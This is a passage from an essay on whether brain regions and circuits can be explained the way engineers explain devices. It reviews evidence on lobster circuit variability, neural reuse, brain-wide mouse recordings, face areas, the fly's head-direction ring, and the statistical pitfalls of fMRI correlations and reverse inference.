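About a fifth of the circuits fired in the right order. The researchers then compared their rhythms with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst. On all 15, 452,516 circuits (2.2%) fell within the animals' range. Some of these had nearly identical rhythms even though their connections differed in strength by a factor of three or more. All 150 combinations of model neurons could produce a realistic rhythm.

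This undermines explanations of the rhythm based on the strength of one connection, because that strength works only in combination with the others. It also makes averages risky. *Failure of averaging in the construction of a conductance-based neuron model* (Golowasch et al., 2002) showed that a model neuron built from the average properties of several working ones may not behave like any of them.

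But the parts of the circuit kept their roles. The pacemaker largely set the speed of the rhythm in every version, and the connection from LP to PY almost always had to be weak, as it is in real animals. The numbers varied, much as two amplifiers can have different components but the same circuit diagram. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025), a study of an updated version of the model, also found that the rhythm tolerates changes in the connections better than changes in the neurons.

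These results show only what is possible in a model. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether simulating millions of circuits can show that real ones vary so much. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, partly answered this by connecting living crab neurons to a simulated one. The crab neurons differed severalfold in their electrical properties, but each could produce a similar rhythm at some setting of the artificial connections. This shows that real neurons can compensate for one another's differences, but not how often animals rely on it. The modelling result has held up. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), seven of 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of their permitted values in circuits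 with closely matched rhythms.

People may show a looser kind of degeneracy. Ozkirli and colleagues cite studies in which the same memory task involved different brain regions when people used different strategies. Each region may still have a stable function, and it may be a mistake to describe that function as performing the memory task.

### One region in many tasks

Michael Anderson, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, made this last point about the whole brain in *Neural reuse* (2010), where he argued that evolution and development keep putting existing circuits to new uses. Broca's area, which textbooks link to speech, is also active when people prepare movements, recognise actions or imitate them. Anderson analysed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments from eleven domains, such as vision, language and reasoning, and found that a typical region was active in tasks from nine of them. Even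 an area covering a thousandth of the cortex was typically active in tasks from more than four domains.

*From Action to Cognition* (Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois, 2021) explains that Anderson started from the brain's high energy use, reasoning that reusing a circuit should take less energy than growing a new one. He predicted that older regions would serve more functions than newer ones, and that recently evolved abilities would draw on more scattered regions. In the imaging data, language did draw on more scattered regions than perception or attention. Reading is more recent still, too recent for evolution to have prepared a region for it. The paper describes research in which learning to read gradually encroached on left-hemisphere areas that respond to faces.

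Brain imaging provides only coarse evidence for this argument, because each point in an image pools a very large number of neurons, and researchers usually average over people whose regions are in slightly different places. In *Language-selective and domain-general regions lie side by side within Broca's area*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) examined people one at a time and found that one part of the area responded to language and little else, while a neighbouring part responded to many kinds of demanding task. A group average would blend the two into a single region that appears to respond to all of these.

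The reuse that remains after this correction counts strongly against naming a region after a task, as with the Donkey Kong transistor, but only weakly against the region having a function. Every game uses the processor's adder, for example, but the adder only ever adds. Anderson distinguished a region's uses from its working, the one operation it might contribute to each use. But nobody has been able to state the working of most regions. If the only description that covers all of a region's uses is as vague as "combines its inputs", then the claim that the region has one function is probably true but nearly useless.

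### A recording from most of the mouse brain

Studies of reuse compare results from different tasks in different laboratories. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups in Europe and the United States, instead recorded from almost the whole brain while mice did a single task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 139 mice in 12 laboratories.

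A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, sometimes very faintly, and the mouse had to bring it to the centre by turning a wheel with its front paws. The mouse got a drop of water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a short wait for a wrong one. For long stretches the patch appeared on one side 80% of the time, so a mouse could do better than chance even when the patch was invisible.

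The researchers inserted thin probes at 699 places on a grid that covered 279 brain regions. Software sorted the signals into 621,733 apparent sources, or units, but many of these combined signals from several neurons. Strict checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of them in 201 regions.

| What the activity tracked | Regions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the patch | 104 | 0.5% |
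| Coming choice of left or right | More than for the patch, by decoding | 4% |
| Reward or error | Nearly all | A significant share in all but a handful of regions |
| Speed of the wheel | 163 of 201 (81%) | More than half in most regions tracked some movement of the nose, paw, pupil or tongue |

Even in the visual cortex, at most about 10% of the neurons responded to which side the patch was on. Signals of the coming choice were strongest in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, which decision research has studied less than the cortex. Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out any model in which only a limited set of systems produces the behaviour.

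The rows of the table are less comparable than they look. The 104 regions come from an analysis that pooled neurons from all the mice and covered the first tenth of a second after the patch appeared, whereas the figure for the wheel comes from decoding 1.2 seconds of movement. A neuron in the visual cortex usually responds to one small part of the visual field, so many of those recorded probably could not have responded to the patch. The reward signals may largely reflect licking, because activity across the brain rose and fell about ten times a second as the water arrived, in time with the animals' licks.

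The map also contains evidence for specialisation. Information about which side the patch was on reached the visual part of the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, after about 34 milliseconds and the primary visual cortex after 42. It reached two further visual areas after 57 and 78 milliseconds, and regions of the midbrain and hindbrain after about 100 to 120. The visual areas responded briefly, whereas the later activity built up gradually, as it might if those regions were preparing a decision. This is roughly the sequence that textbooks describe, but it occurred amid a very large amount of other activity, most of it unrelated to the task. The map cannot show which regions use the signals they carry.

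### The case against localization

Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024) combine several of these findings in *The tip of the iceberg* into a position they call anti-localizationism. They reject the assumptions that each brain area is specialised for one kind of mental process, that each process has one place, and that an area's function is intrinsic to it. They argue instead that areas are reused across different kinds of process, that different areas can support the same process (degeneracy), and that what an area does depends on the state of the network around it and the demands of the moment.

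They also argue that standard methods make brain function look more localized than it is. A typical imaging analysis tests each point separately and displays only those that pass a strict threshold, so a signal spread over most of the brain appears as a few bright spots. Researchers then target those spots in the next study. This criticism seems right, and it applies to a lot of published work.

Noble and colleagues reject equipotentialism, the view that all parts of the brain are interchangeable. Karl Lashley came close to this view after finding that rats' performance seemed to depend on how much cortex he removed and not on where. Ptak and colleagues mention a later reanalysis of some of his data, in which damage of any size to the parietal cortex impaired the rats in mazes. Noble and colleagues also expect more specialised circuits for basic sensory processing and for urgent reactions,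 like a frog catching a fly. So their disagreement with moderate localizationists is mainly about memory, reasoning, emotion and mental illness.

Noble and colleagues' philosophical argument is weaker. Different kinds of hardware can run the same program, so in principle different brain mechanisms can support the same mental process. They take this as a major obstacle to reducing the mind to brain mechanisms. The argument shows that a general theory of memory might not mention any one brain structure, but your memory could still depend on a particular part of your brain. In the same way, a game can run on many kinds of chip, yet each chip does addition in a particular place.

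### Faces and grids

There is also good opposing evidence, and the most familiar concerns faces. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces after damage to a small part of the brain, a condition called prosopagnosia. In *The Fusiform Face Area*, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) scanned 15 healthy people and found that, in 12 of them, a region on the underside of the brain responded more to faces than to common objects. To test other explanations, they compared faces with scrambled faces, houses and hands. The region still responded more to faces, so it was not merely responding to detail, to any member of a category or to any body part.

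Electrical stimulation supports the same conclusion, which matters because activity alone can mislead, as it did with the chip's tuned transistors. *Electrical stimulation of human fusiform face-selective regions distorts face perception* (Parvizi et al., 2012) describes a patient who had electrodes on his brain to treat his epilepsy. When the researchers passed current through two electrodes over face-selective areas, the faces of people in the room looked distorted to him, but other objects looked the same. Faces did not change when the researchers only pretended to stimulate, or when they stimulated nearby electrodes that were not face-selective. He could still name pictures of famous people on a computer, so the current disturbed how faces looked more than his ability to identify them.

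Decoders can extract information about objects other than faces from face-selective areas, which suggested to some researchers that these areas are not specialised. Schalk, Kanwisher and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, addressed this objection by stimulating the face area of another patient. He saw an illusory face on whatever he was looking at, but the object itself did not change. Each of these studies had a single patient, but the effects were specific and would be hard to explain if the region were general-purpose.

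This is strong evidence for where something happens, but it doesn't explain how the region gets from an image to a face. It therefore supports attributing a function to the region, but doesn't provide the decomposition that an engineer's explanation would need.

Grid cells have a more exact description. Hafting and colleagues (2005), in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, recorded from neurons near the hippocampus as rats wandered around an enclosure. Each cell fired at many places, and these places formed a regular pattern of triangles across the floor, although nothing on the floor was triangular. Theorists had models that could produce this pattern if connections between the cells confined their joint activity to a doughnut-shaped surface. Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded more than a hundred grid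 cells at once and found that their joint activity lay on such a surface. It did so even when the rats slept, so the shape did not come from what they were seeing.

In *Mapping of a non-spatial dimension by the hippocampal–entorhinal circuit* (2017), Aronov, Nevers and Tank trained rats to change the pitch of a sound with a joystick. Some of the cells that fired at particular places, including grid cells, also fired at particular pitches. "Represents location" is therefore too narrow a description of these cells' function, though the mechanism may be the same for place and pitch.

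### The fly's compass

The best case for assigning a neat function to part of a brain is a circuit of a few cell types in the fruit fly that tracks the direction the fly is facing. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, held a fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a floating ball, surrounded by a display that moved as the fly turned. They watched a set of neurons, here called compass neurons, whose branches divide a doughnut-shaped structure into wedges. A single patch of activity moved around the doughnut as the fly turned, like the needle of a compass. The patch kept moving with the fly's turns in the dark and stayed in place when the fly stood still.

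The circuit works like this:

1. Active compass neurons excite their neighbours in the ring, partly through other cells, and also drive inhibition that spreads much more widely. Activity therefore keeps itself going in one patch and dies out everywhere else.
2. The compass neurons send a copy of the patch to each half of a second structure, called the protocerebral bridge.
3. Another set of neurons, the shifters, carries both copies back to the ring, about an eighth of a turn out of place. Those from one half of the bridge are displaced clockwise and those from the other half anticlockwise.
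4. When the fly walks straight ahead, the two sets of shifters are equally active and their effects balance. When it turns, signals about the turn make one set more active, and the patch moves towards that side.
5. Neurons that carry visual information inhibit parts of the ring and pull the patch to the position that matches the surroundings, which corrects the errors that build up in the dark.

Imagine eight positions around the ring with the patch at position 3. The clockwise shifters excite position 4 and the anticlockwise shifters excite position 2. If both deliver one unit of excitation, the patch stays where it is. If a turn raises the first to 1.5 and lowers the second to 0.5, position 4 gains the advantage, the inhibition suppresses the old position, and the patch moves on by one. A faster turn produces a greater imbalance and a faster movement. In effect, the circuit computes:

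new heading = old heading + turning speed × time

and starts again from zero after a full circle.

This explanation is so convincing because theory, anatomy and activity support it separately. Skaggs and colleagues (1995), in *A model of the neural basis of the rat's sense of direction*, proposed a ring with two sets of shifting cells long before anyone saw one in a fly. Hulse and colleagues (2021), in *A connectome of the* Drosophila *central complex*, mapped the connections, including the displaced ones. Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the* Drosophila *central brain*, used light to create a second patch of activity elsewhere on the ring, and the original patch disappeared, as expected from the wide inhibition.

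Yet a single compass neuron doesn't stand for a fixed direction. When two flies face the same landmark, the patch of activity may be at the top of the ring in one and at the bottom in the other. A neuron's activity indicates a direction only in relation to the rest of the ring. This fits the anti-localizationist view that a part's function depends on its context, but we can still fully understand the circuit as a compass.

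### What the explained circuits have in common

A circuit's size doesn't seem to be the main factor in how well it can be explained. The lobster's circuit is smaller than the fly's compass, and its parts have clear roles, but nobody can infer the strength of its connections from the rhythm it produces. The fly's compass is laid out in a ring, like the headings it represents, so researchers could see its structure. A visible ring helps with discovery, but explanation may not depend on it. In mice, the cells that track head direction are not arranged in a visible ring, but Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *The intrinsic attractor manifold and population dynamics of a canonical cognitive circuit*, plotted the joint activity of many such cells and found that it formed a ring, both in waking and in dreaming sleep.

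For both the compass and the grid cells, somebody could write down the variable before explaining the mechanism. A heading is a single angle. Anything that tracks it must hold a value, add turns to it and correct it against landmarks, so theorists knew roughly what to look for. The fly also needs its heading in nearly everything it does, and a circuit that always does the same job doesn't need to be rearranged. Prefrontal cortex has to handle whatever rule an experimenter invents, so it is much harder to predict which variables it should represent. The monkeys that learned the colour-and-shape rule fit this account quite well, because their neurons became easier to describe as one variable came to matter and the others stopped mattering.

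Researchers also have better tools for studying flies, and can find and control the same type of cell in different flies. Part of the difference between the compass and the prefrontal cortex may therefore come from the current limits of researchers' tools and ideas. The well-explained circuits are a biased sample, since researchers chose many of them because they looked tractable. Nobody knows how much of a mouse's or a person's brain would look like the fly's compass to someone who had guessed the right variables.

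## What does a correlation between brain activity and behaviour explain?

Most of what people believe about the functions of areas in the healthy human brain comes from correlations. Researchers measure activity in many places while someone does a task, and look for the places where it changes with the task. People use results of this kind to support three different claims:

1. Activity in a region varies with X, where X might be a face, a choice or a mood.
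2. A decoder can recover X from the activity.
3. The brain uses the activity to do X.

The third claim needs a different kind of evidence from the other two. In the microprocessor, the activity of some transistors varied with pixel brightness, but those transistors played no direct part in setting it.

### From blood to a coloured map

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (functional MRI), the usual way to map brain activity in people, detects changes in blood oxygen through the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, slightly disturbs the scanner's magnetic field after releasing its oxygen, which weakens the signal nearby. More active neurons use more oxygen, which on its own would weaken the signal. But within a few seconds, nearby vessels supply far more fresh blood than the neurons need, so the signal rises. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues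 (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured these changes separately in 40 people. In the areas where the signal rose during mental arithmetic, oxygen use rose by 3.1%, blood flow by 6.5% and the signal by only 0.37%.

The scanner records the signal in voxels, which are blocks of tissue two or three millimetres across that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. To find out where arithmetic makes a difference, researchers fit an equation like this one to each voxel:

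signal(t) = b₁ × arithmetic(t) + b₂ × control task(t) + constant + noise

Here arithmetic(t) is the delayed, smoothed response expected from a voxel that responds to arithmetic, b₁ is the size of that response, and b₂ is the size of the response to the control task. Researchers divide the difference b₁ − b₂ by its uncertainty and colour the voxel if the result passes a threshold. A coloured voxel therefore means they are confident that the signal there differed between the two tasks. An area that responded equally strongly to both tasks stays blank, and a different control task would produce a different map.

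Researchers also disagree about how well the blood signal reflects neural activity. Epp and colleagues reported that in about 40% of the voxels with a significant change in signal, oxygen use had changed in the opposite direction. In one set of voxels, for example, the signal fell by 0.29% during arithmetic while oxygen use rose by 1.68%, because blood flow had hardly changed. Other researchers reanalysed the data from 38 of the participants and found that the oxygen estimates varied too much between people to give a reliable direction in 77% of the voxels. Among voxels where the signal rose, oxygen use reliably rose in 26% and fell in only 0.4%. Among voxels where the signal fell, oxygen use reliably rose in about 15% and fell in under 2%. The bright spots on a typical map therefore probably do mark places where neurons became more active, but a drop in the signal is poor evidence that neurons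 became less active.

### Varies, decodable, used

Recording from single neurons avoids the problem with blood-based measurements but leaves most of the others. Ozkirli and colleagues describe a classic method that compares two curves. One shows how an animal's accuracy improves as a stimulus gets stronger, and the other shows how the chance of a neuron responding rises with the same stimulus. If the curves match, the neuron carries enough information to account for the animal's performance. But thousands of other neurons may carry as much, and the animal may rely on those instead. When an experimenter picks the stimulus at random, a correlation between the stimulus and the neuron's response shows that the stimulus affected the neuron, but it can't show that the neuron affected the behaviour.

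A decoder combines signals from many neurons or voxels. In *Adaptation supports short-term memory in a visual change detection task*, researchers recorded from 57 to 310 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice that had to notice when a picture changed. Their decoder identified which of eight pictures was on the screen with 86.7% accuracy (chance was 12.5%) and whether the picture had just changed with 79.4% accuracy (chance was 50%). The neurons that mattered most for detecting a change were those whose response had declined while the same picture repeated. This is a useful clue to how a mouse might do the task, but it doesn't prove that the mouse does it that way.

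Successful decoding can mislead. All the visual information that reaches the brain passes through the retina, so a powerful enough decoder could tell from retinal activity whether a photograph contains a face, but this wouldn't show that the retina recognises faces. Researchers usually limit themselves to decoders that take a weighted sum and apply a threshold, because a downstream neuron could do roughly the same.

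A decoder may also detect something other than what researchers intended. In *Decoding Visual Spatial Attention Control*, people in a scanner attended to the left or the right after seeing one of two symbols. A decoder could tell the two states apart, but it might have been detecting which symbol they saw. The researchers therefore added trials in which a single symbol was the cue for people to choose a side, and decoding still worked. Timing also limits what a correlation can explain. *Encoding of cerebellar dentate neuron activity during visual attention in rhesus macaques* reports that, for more than a second after a monkey made a choice, single cells carried information about whether it was right or wrong. That late activity didn't produce the choice.

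Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argue in *Decoding the Brain* that being able to decode information from brain activity does not by itself show that the brain represents that information. They think the case is stronger if the activity also predicts behaviour. They describe an early test by Williams and colleagues, who looked for areas where a shape was easier to decode on trials that people got right than on trials they got wrong. This was true of a higher visual area but not of the earlier ones, even though a decoder could recover the shape from those too.

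Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, applied a more detailed test across the visual system. Fifteen people in a scanner viewed 92 pictures of animate and inanimate things while doing an unrelated task. At each point in the brain, a decoder found the boundary that best separated the activity patterns for the two categories. Other people then sorted the same pictures online as fast as they could. If the brain decides in a similar way to the decoder, people should sort a picture faster when its pattern lies farther from the boundary, because it is a clearer case. A second experiment used 118 other pictures and covered the whole brain.

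| People had to decide between | Voxels where a decoder could tell | Voxels that predicted sorting speed |
|---|---|---|
| Animate and inanimate (first experiment) | 11,745 | 6,410, for animate things only |
| Animate and inanimate (second experiment) | 8,824 | 2,015, for animate things only |
| Face and body | 10,661 | 226, for faces only |
| Human and animal | 4,863 | 0 |
| Food and anything else | 1,092 | 154, for things other than food only |

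In the second experiment, a decoder could recover the category even from prefrontal cortex, where nothing predicted how fast people sorted. Grootswagers and colleagues caution that a voxel that fails the test may still matter in another task, or the brain may read it in a way that the decoder doesn't imitate. A voxel may also pass because of a third factor. Colourful objects, for instance, might be both easier to decode and easier to recognise. The test therefore finds information in a form that the brain could use, but they say that only an intervention could show that the brain does use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite this experiment in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* when they draw the same distinction for artificial networks.

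### Reasoning backwards from a bright spot

Scanning studies usually start with a known task and look for the regions it activates. Reverse inference means concluding from activity in a region that a particular mental process took place. Poldrack (2006) called this practice an epidemic in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* and acknowledged that he had done it himself. One of his examples is a study of mother rats, in which a region that responds to rewards was more active when they suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that the rats found suckling more rewarding.

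The inference would be airtight only if the region were active for that process and nothing else. Otherwise its strength depends on how often the region is active without the process, and on how likely the process was to begin with (the prior). Bayes' rule combines them:

P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) ÷ P(active)

P(active) = P(active | process) × P(process) + P(active | no process) × P(no process)

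Suppose a brain region is active in 80% of the tasks that involve a particular process and 40% of those that don't. If 50 of 100 tasks involve the process, the region will be active in 40 of them and in 20 of the other 50. Seeing the region active therefore raises the probability that the process is involved from 50% to 67% (40 of 60). If only 20 of the 100 tasks involve the process, the region will be active in 16 of them and in 32 of the other 80, so the probability rises from 20% to 33% (16 of 48). In the second case, the process is still probably absent when the region is active, even though the region is twice as likely to be active with the process as without it.

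Poldrack did this calculation for Broca's area and language, using a database of 3,222 comparisons from published scanning studies. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that didn't (8%), so more than half of the comparisons in which it was active didn't involve language. If the prior probability that a task involves language is 50%, activity in the area raises it to 69%, because it multiplies the odds by 2.3. Statisticians call this multiplier the Bayes factor and by convention treat anything between 1 and 3 as weak evidence.

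The 2.3 came from a cube 20 millimetres wide. Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of other sizes around the same point, and the smaller ones were more selective:

| Width of the cube | Bayes factor | A prior of 50% becomes | A prior of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 82% | 53% |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 71% | 38% |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 69% | 36% |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 63% | 30% |

This fits the later discovery that Broca's area has separate language and general-purpose parts. Broca's area as usually defined is about the volume of a cube 28 millimetres on each side, so the textbook label is too coarse to support a strong inference. The category "language" is also too coarse, because it covers sounds, grammar and meaning, and a database sorted that way provides little evidence about any one of them. Published experiments also aren't a fair sample of what people do with their brains.

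Researchers can strengthen a reverse inference, which infers a mental process from brain activity, by finding other evidence for that process. Poldrack's example is a study by Greene and colleagues, who saw extra activity in several regions when people considered moral dilemmas about harming someone directly, and took it as a sign of emotion. In those dilemmas, people also took longer to approve of the harm than to reject it, which suggests that they were overcoming some resistance. This evidence raises the prior probability that emotion was involved, so the inference is more believable than it would be from the scans alone.

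Another improvement is to use the pattern of activity across the whole brain, which may be more specific to a mental state than activity in any one region. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (2017) warned that the decoders in most such studies could tell apart only a few chosen states, and that there was little evidence they would work at new sites or on new groups of people. Researchers have since trained decoders on public collections of brain images from many laboratories, as in *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* (2022), partly to make reverse inference more reliable. Mistaken inferences are more serious in legal and social uses, the subject of *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025), which points out that a pattern found in anxious people is evidence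 of anxiety only if other states don't produce it as well.

Brain scans can sometimes help decide between psychological theories without reverse inference, an approach Henson (2006) calls forward inference. For example, theorists disagree about whether finding a face familiar and remembering where you met the person are weaker and stronger forms of one process or two separate processes. If the two kinds of memory produced qualitatively different patterns of brain activity, that would be evidence for two processes, even if nobody knew what any of the regions does.

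### Dead salmon, circular selection and small samples

From 2009 onwards, researchers found that many published correlations between brain activity and behaviour were not real, or were much smaller than reported.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in emotional situations, and asked it to judge what they were feeling. They analysed the scans with standard software. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 responded significantly to the photographs, including a small cluster in the brain. The reason is that they had tested each voxel separately and accepted any with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing by luck. A human scan has about 130,000 voxels, so around 130 would pass even if nothing were happening. The simplest correction divides the usual limit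 of 5% by the number of tests, so that each voxel needs odds of less than 1 in 2.6 million. When Bennett and colleagues applied standard corrections, the salmon's activity disappeared. Such corrections already existed, but Bennett and colleagues said that researchers often ignored them. (Interpretability researchers have since found counterparts of the salmon in artificial networks with random weights.)

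The same year, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, questioned studies that reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality. Neither a scan nor a questionnaire gives quite the same result twice, and this limits how well they can agree:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scan × reliability of the questionnaire)

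Even if brain activity and behaviour were perfectly related, measuring them with plausible reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 should give a correlation of only about 0.75. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations. More than half had calculated the correlation in every voxel, kept the voxels above a threshold, and reported the average of those. This method is circular because the threshold itself guarantees a high average. In a study of 16 people, a voxel needs a correlation of about 0.74 to pass a significance threshold of 0.001, so the voxels that pass will average more than that whatever the true correlation is. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the voxels with half of the data and measuring the correlation in the other half.

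The replies were heated. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) defended the search across all voxels as a valid way to find regions with a reliable correlation, and estimated that it exaggerated correlations by only about 0.12 on average. In their *Commentary on Vul et al.*, Nichols and Poline (2009) thought the criticism was overstated and that specialists already knew its main points. According to Discover's *The Voodoo Strikes Back*, Vul and colleagues replied by distinguishing this common error from a much more serious one that they knew of in only two papers. The two sides were partly answering different questions. A properly corrected search can show that a correlation exists, as the defenders said, but it will still overestimate the correlation's size in the selected voxels.

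Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) exposed a separate problem in *Cluster failure*. They took scans of 499 resting people, divided them into random groups, and ran about three million analyses as if the people had been doing tasks. Any effect had to be false, so about 5% of the analyses should have found one. With some common settings, up to 70% did. The fault lay in tests of whether a patch of voxels was larger than chance would produce. The software assumed that the similarity between neighbouring voxels falls off quickly with distance. It falls off more slowly in real brains, so large patches arise by chance more often than the formula allowed. Tests of single voxels were not too lenient. The researchers first cast doubt on some 40,000 studies but later corrected that claim, and Nichols estimated that about 3,500 had used the riskiest settings. A stricter starting threshold greatly reduces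 the problem, as does shuffling the labels on the data many times to see how large the patches get by chance.

Even valid methods leave researchers with choices that can affect their conclusions. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles, along with nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant effect, and for three others only about 6% did. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did, so a reader's conclusion would have depended on which team's article they saw. But most of the teams' maps looked very similar before they applied a threshold, which suggests that they disagreed less about the brain activity than about where to set the threshold.

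Marek and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, examined comparisons between people, such as whether those with higher test scores have different brains. In data from about 50,000 people, the median correlation between a brain measure and a trait was 0.01, and the largest they could replicate was 0.16. A typical scanning study had about 25 participants, and in a sample that small, a true correlation of 0.1 can easily be measured as anything from −0.4 to 0.6. The studies that find the largest correlations are also the most likely to be published. This helps to explain the failures that Ozkirli and colleagues describe. For example, a later study couldn't reproduce a reported link between political views and the volume of two brain regions.

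Critics replied that Marek and colleagues' title was too sweeping. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) showed that models combining many brain measures can sometimes replicate with a few hundred people, if researchers test the models on people whose data weren't used to build them. Marek and colleagues' finding also doesn't apply to the many studies that compare the same person's brain in two tasks, where effects are much larger. The study that found the face area made this kind of comparison and needed only a small group. But Kanwisher, who co-wrote that study, told Science News (*Trawling the brain*) that many published findings in the field were unlikely to replicate.

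Practice has improved since then. Researchers now routinely correct for multiple tests, more of them register their analyses in advance and share their data, and projects such as UK Biobank scan tens of thousands of people. Data sharing allowed others to check Epp and colleagues' 40% figure within months.

### What better statistics leave open

These reforms help researchers find out whether a correlation is real and how large it is, but they don't show that the brain uses the activity. Jonas and Kording's recordings from the microprocessor were complete and free of noise, and the tuned transistors were still misleading. The brain-wide recordings from mice raise the same problem on a larger scale, since activity related to movement appeared nearly everywhere.

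A strong correlation may not even be the best guide to where to look for the causes of a behaviour. Katz and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from two brain areas while monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Neurons in an area called LIP followed the monkeys' decisions closely, while neurons in MT, an area that responds to motion, were much more weakly related to them. Yet the monkeys judged the dots about as well as before when the researchers silenced LIP with a drug, and much worse when they silenced MT. Jeurissen and colleagues (2022) later found that silencing LIP did affect decisions at first, but that the monkeys then compensated. LIP may well contribute to the decisions, then, but more recordings without silencing couldn't have settled whether it does.

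### What correlations are good for

For many purposes, we don't need to know whether the brain uses the activity that correlates with behaviour. Hebart and Baker (2017) distinguish decoding for prediction from decoding for interpretation. Someone who only wants to predict can use any signal, as long as they show that it works on new cases.

Some patients who can't move or speak after a brain injury are conscious, and brain recordings can help identify them. In *Detection of Brain Activation in Unresponsive Patients with Acute Brain Injury*, Claassen and colleagues (2019) asked 104 unresponsive patients to keep opening and closing a hand, and then to stop, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. In 16 of them, a decoder could distinguish the two instructions. A year later, 44% of these 16 could look after themselves for at least eight hours a day, compared with 14% of the others.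 These figures are rough because the first group was so small, but they could matter a great deal to a family deciding about treatment.

Surgeons use maps of brain function to plan operations. Before removing part of a temporal lobe to treat epilepsy, they need to know which side of the brain the patient relies on for language. In the older test, doctors inject a drug into an artery to put one half of the brain to sleep, then check whether the patient can still speak. In a 2017 guideline, the American Academy of Neurology accepted functional MRI as an alternative for several kinds of epilepsy, though it rated the evidence as weak. A surgeon operating near a language area may still wake the patient and stimulate the surface of the brain before cutting. Noble and colleagues oppose localizationism but list surgical planning among the applications where it has shown promise.

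Brain–computer interfaces rely on decoding alone. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) describes one that works without any account of how its user's brain plans a sentence. It recorded activity from 256 electrodes implanted in the brain of a man whom motor neurone disease had left almost unable to speak intelligibly. As he tried to talk, a decoder turned the activity into words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and a language model helped by choosing likely sentences. After some training, the system got 97.5% of the words right.

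Correlations can also help researchers choose where to intervene. Cole and colleagues (2022) treated severe depression with magnetic pulses. They used functional MRI to choose a target in each patient's frontal cortex where activity tended to fall when it rose in a deeper region linked to depression. Four weeks after treatment, symptoms had declined by an average of 52.5% in patients who received the pulses and 11.1% in those who received a sham treatment. The trial had only 29 patients. It also didn't compare this way of choosing the target with any other, so the scans may have added little to the benefit. The evidence that scans help is stronger for the face area, where researchers used them to decide where to apply the current that made faces look distorted.

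## Would a full wiring diagram and precise interventions explain a brain?

Correlations are weak evidence of how a brain works, so people usually propose two other methods. One is to map every connection, so that researchers can trace how a signal could travel from neuron to neuron. The other is to switch chosen neurons on or off and watch how behaviour changes. Jonas and Kording did both with their microprocessor and learned little about how it computes, but neuroscientists have since asked narrower questions with these tools and got better answers.

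### What a connectome contains

To make a connectome, researchers preserve a brain, image it in extremely thin layers with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from one image to the next, mostly with software. They end up with the shape of every neuron and the number of synapses between each pair. That number is a rough guide to how strongly one neuron affects another, but the images leave out a lot:

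- They don't directly show how strong a single synapse is, or whether it excites or inhibits. Researchers can often predict the second from the chemical that the neuron seems to release.
- They don't show a neuron's electrical properties, such as how easily it fires or whether it fires without any input.
- They don't show the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that can spread beyond a synapse and change how many neurons respond.

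These gaps matter even in a circuit of one neuron. Suppose a neuron excites itself through ten synapses, and each synapse passes back 9% of the neuron's activity at every step. The activity falls by 10% at each step, to about a third of its starting level after ten steps. If each synapse passes back 11% instead, the activity more than doubles in ten steps. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases, just as the wiring diagram of Lazebnik's radio is the same before and after someone mistunes it.

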